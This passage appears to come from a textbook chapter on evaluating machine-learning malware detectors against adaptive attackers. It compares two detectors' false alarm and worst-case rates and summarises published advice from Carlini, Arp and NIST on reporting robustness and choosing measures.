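| Detection rate under adaptive attack | 12% | 64% | Whether to rely on the detector against attackers who study it |
| Median number of changes needed to evade | 4 | 31 | How much extra work attackers may need |
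| Certified detection rate | 0% | 35% | How much detection to promise against any attack within the limit |

A leads B by seven points in the first row, but A's false positive rate is ten times B's, so the two detectors do not follow the same threshold rule. At equal false positive rates, A's lead might shrink or disappear, so the first row alone does not give a buyer enough reason to choose A.

The adaptive and certified rates put A's worst-case detection rate between 0% and 12%, and B's between 35% and 64%. These ranges do not overlap, so B is better in the worst case on these seeds, even if someone later finds a stronger attack on it. This conclusion depends on the certificate and the attack covering the same changes. If the certificate covered only five changes, we could not conclude that B is better, because A might still catch nearly half of the seeds after changes that small.

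B also creates less work. With 100,000 harmless files a day, A would raise about 1,000 false alarms and B about 100. An analyst who can check 12 alerts an hour would need about 83 hours for A's false alarms and about eight for B's. Because attacks are rare, false alarms could easily outnumber real ones.

A might still be the better choice if few attackers adapt. If a fraction *a* of attacks are adapted to the detector, A catches 98 − 86*a* percent of all attacks and B catches 91 − 27*a* percent, so A catches more as long as *a* is below about 0.12. An organisation that mainly faces people running the published generator could prefer A, particularly if a slower automatic analysis checks every flagged file before a person sees it. But the share of adapted attacks may grow after deployment, since half of the seeds need at most four changes to get past A.

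The number of attacks matters too. If the organisation receives 1,000 files a day from the generator, A catches 70 more than B and raises 900 more false alarms, about 13 for each extra attack caught. If it receives ten a day, A raises nearly 1,300 extra false alarms for each extra attack caught.

Running both detectors and blocking any file that either flags would catch at least 98% of the generator's files and keep B's worst-case protection, with a false positive rate between 1% and 1.1%. The organisation would have to pay for two detectors and accept A's false alarms.

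NIST recommends comparing defences on all the relevant measures together. One defence is a clear improvement on another only if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the rest. B does not meet this standard, because A catches more of the fixed generator's files. The standard prevents overstatement, but choosing between defences often still requires judgement. In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, adding older malware to the MalGuise training made the attack slightly less successful, so the resulting detector was better on one measure. Few operators would choose it, though, because it detected less than half as much unaltered malware and took 18.4 hours to prepare each month instead of 0.76.

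### What a report should contain

Carlini and colleagues argue that a claim of robustness needs a precise threat model because nobody can otherwise prove it wrong. Their paper includes a checklist for evaluations, and they warn that following it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Combined with the earlier sections, their advice suggests that a report should include:

- the purpose of the test and the full threat model
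- the source and date of the seeds and benign inputs, and the number excluded at each step
- the threshold, the data used to set it and the false positive rate on separate data
- detection rates on unaltered malicious inputs and at several attack strengths
- every attack used, with its settings, number of attempts and date, and the evidence that it was strong enough
- results for each seed, with confidence intervals that allow for related samples
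- the judge's error rates for each system
- the code and the exact trained model used in the test

The last item saves other researchers a lot of work. The team that re-tested a group of defences in 2018 spent five times longer rebuilding them than evaluating them. Carlini and colleagues also prefer a short table of varied attacks, each adapted to the defence, to a long table of nearly identical ones. If later work has reduced an earlier defence's accuracy under attack from 99% to 80%, researchers should compare new defences with the 80% figure.

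Their checklist recommends extending the test until the attack succeeds every time, because an attack with no limit on its changes should always succeed. This recommendation needs care outside image recognition. As noted earlier, some malware samples may have no working version that evades the detector, so a failure on them does not necessarily mean that the attack is flawed.

Published research often falls short of these standards. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls. Every paper had at least three. Data that did not represent the real problem affected 90% of the papers, at least in part, and 73% trained or tuned models with information that would not be available in practice. More than half had an unsuitable threat model, unsuitable performance measures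 or only laboratory tests. The papers discussed only 22% of these problems. The sample is small and the reviewers had to use judgement, but they worked in pairs and agreed closely.

An experiment in the same study shows how much unrepresentative data can matter. The researchers trained an Android malware detector on benign apps from Google Play and malware from Chinese app stores, and it caught 96.4% of the malware in the test, but only 84.6% when all the apps came from Google Play. The detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from, and Google Play's web address was one of the five strongest signs of a benign app. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

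Arp and colleagues also advise against removing test samples with uncertain labels, since these may be the hardest cases. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends studying their list of pitfalls before designing an experiment and says this is a better use of a week than further tuning.

### Choosing measures for a purpose

An evaluation need not weight every measure equally. Carlini and colleagues point out that a test of a spam filter whose attackers cannot see the model should differ from a worst-case test of a self-driving car's vision system. The table lists suggested starting points for four common purposes.

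| Purpose | Main evidence | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test after an update | Stored attacks that the old version caught and the new one misses, at the same false positive rate | Fresh attacks on both versions |
| Purchase | Detection rates for all products under the same conditions, with false positives measured on the buyer's own files | Recent real attacks and an independent adaptive test |
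| Deployment | Expected false alarms per day, and detection of the attacks the organisation is likely to face | Attempts or time needed to evade, and what happens after an alarm |
| Research claim of robustness | Detection under attacks adapted to the defence, with evidence that they were strong | Certified detection rate, and tests by other teams |

A fixed generator is enough for the main part of a regression test, but not for a research claim about attackers who adapt to the detector. NIST advises researchers who propose a defence to try to break it themselves, including with kinds of attack they did not design it to stop.

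Buyers often cannot run adaptive attacks themselves, but they can ask who ran them against a vendor's product, how much access and time the testers had, and whether the vendor has changed the product since. They can also measure false alarms by running each product on their own files with blocking turned off.

Operators need to repeat the tests after deployment. NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could do. It still considers testing before deployment worthwhile, because blocking known attacks can make success too difficult for some attackers. For high-stakes uses, it suggests organisations may also need protections that do not depend on test results.
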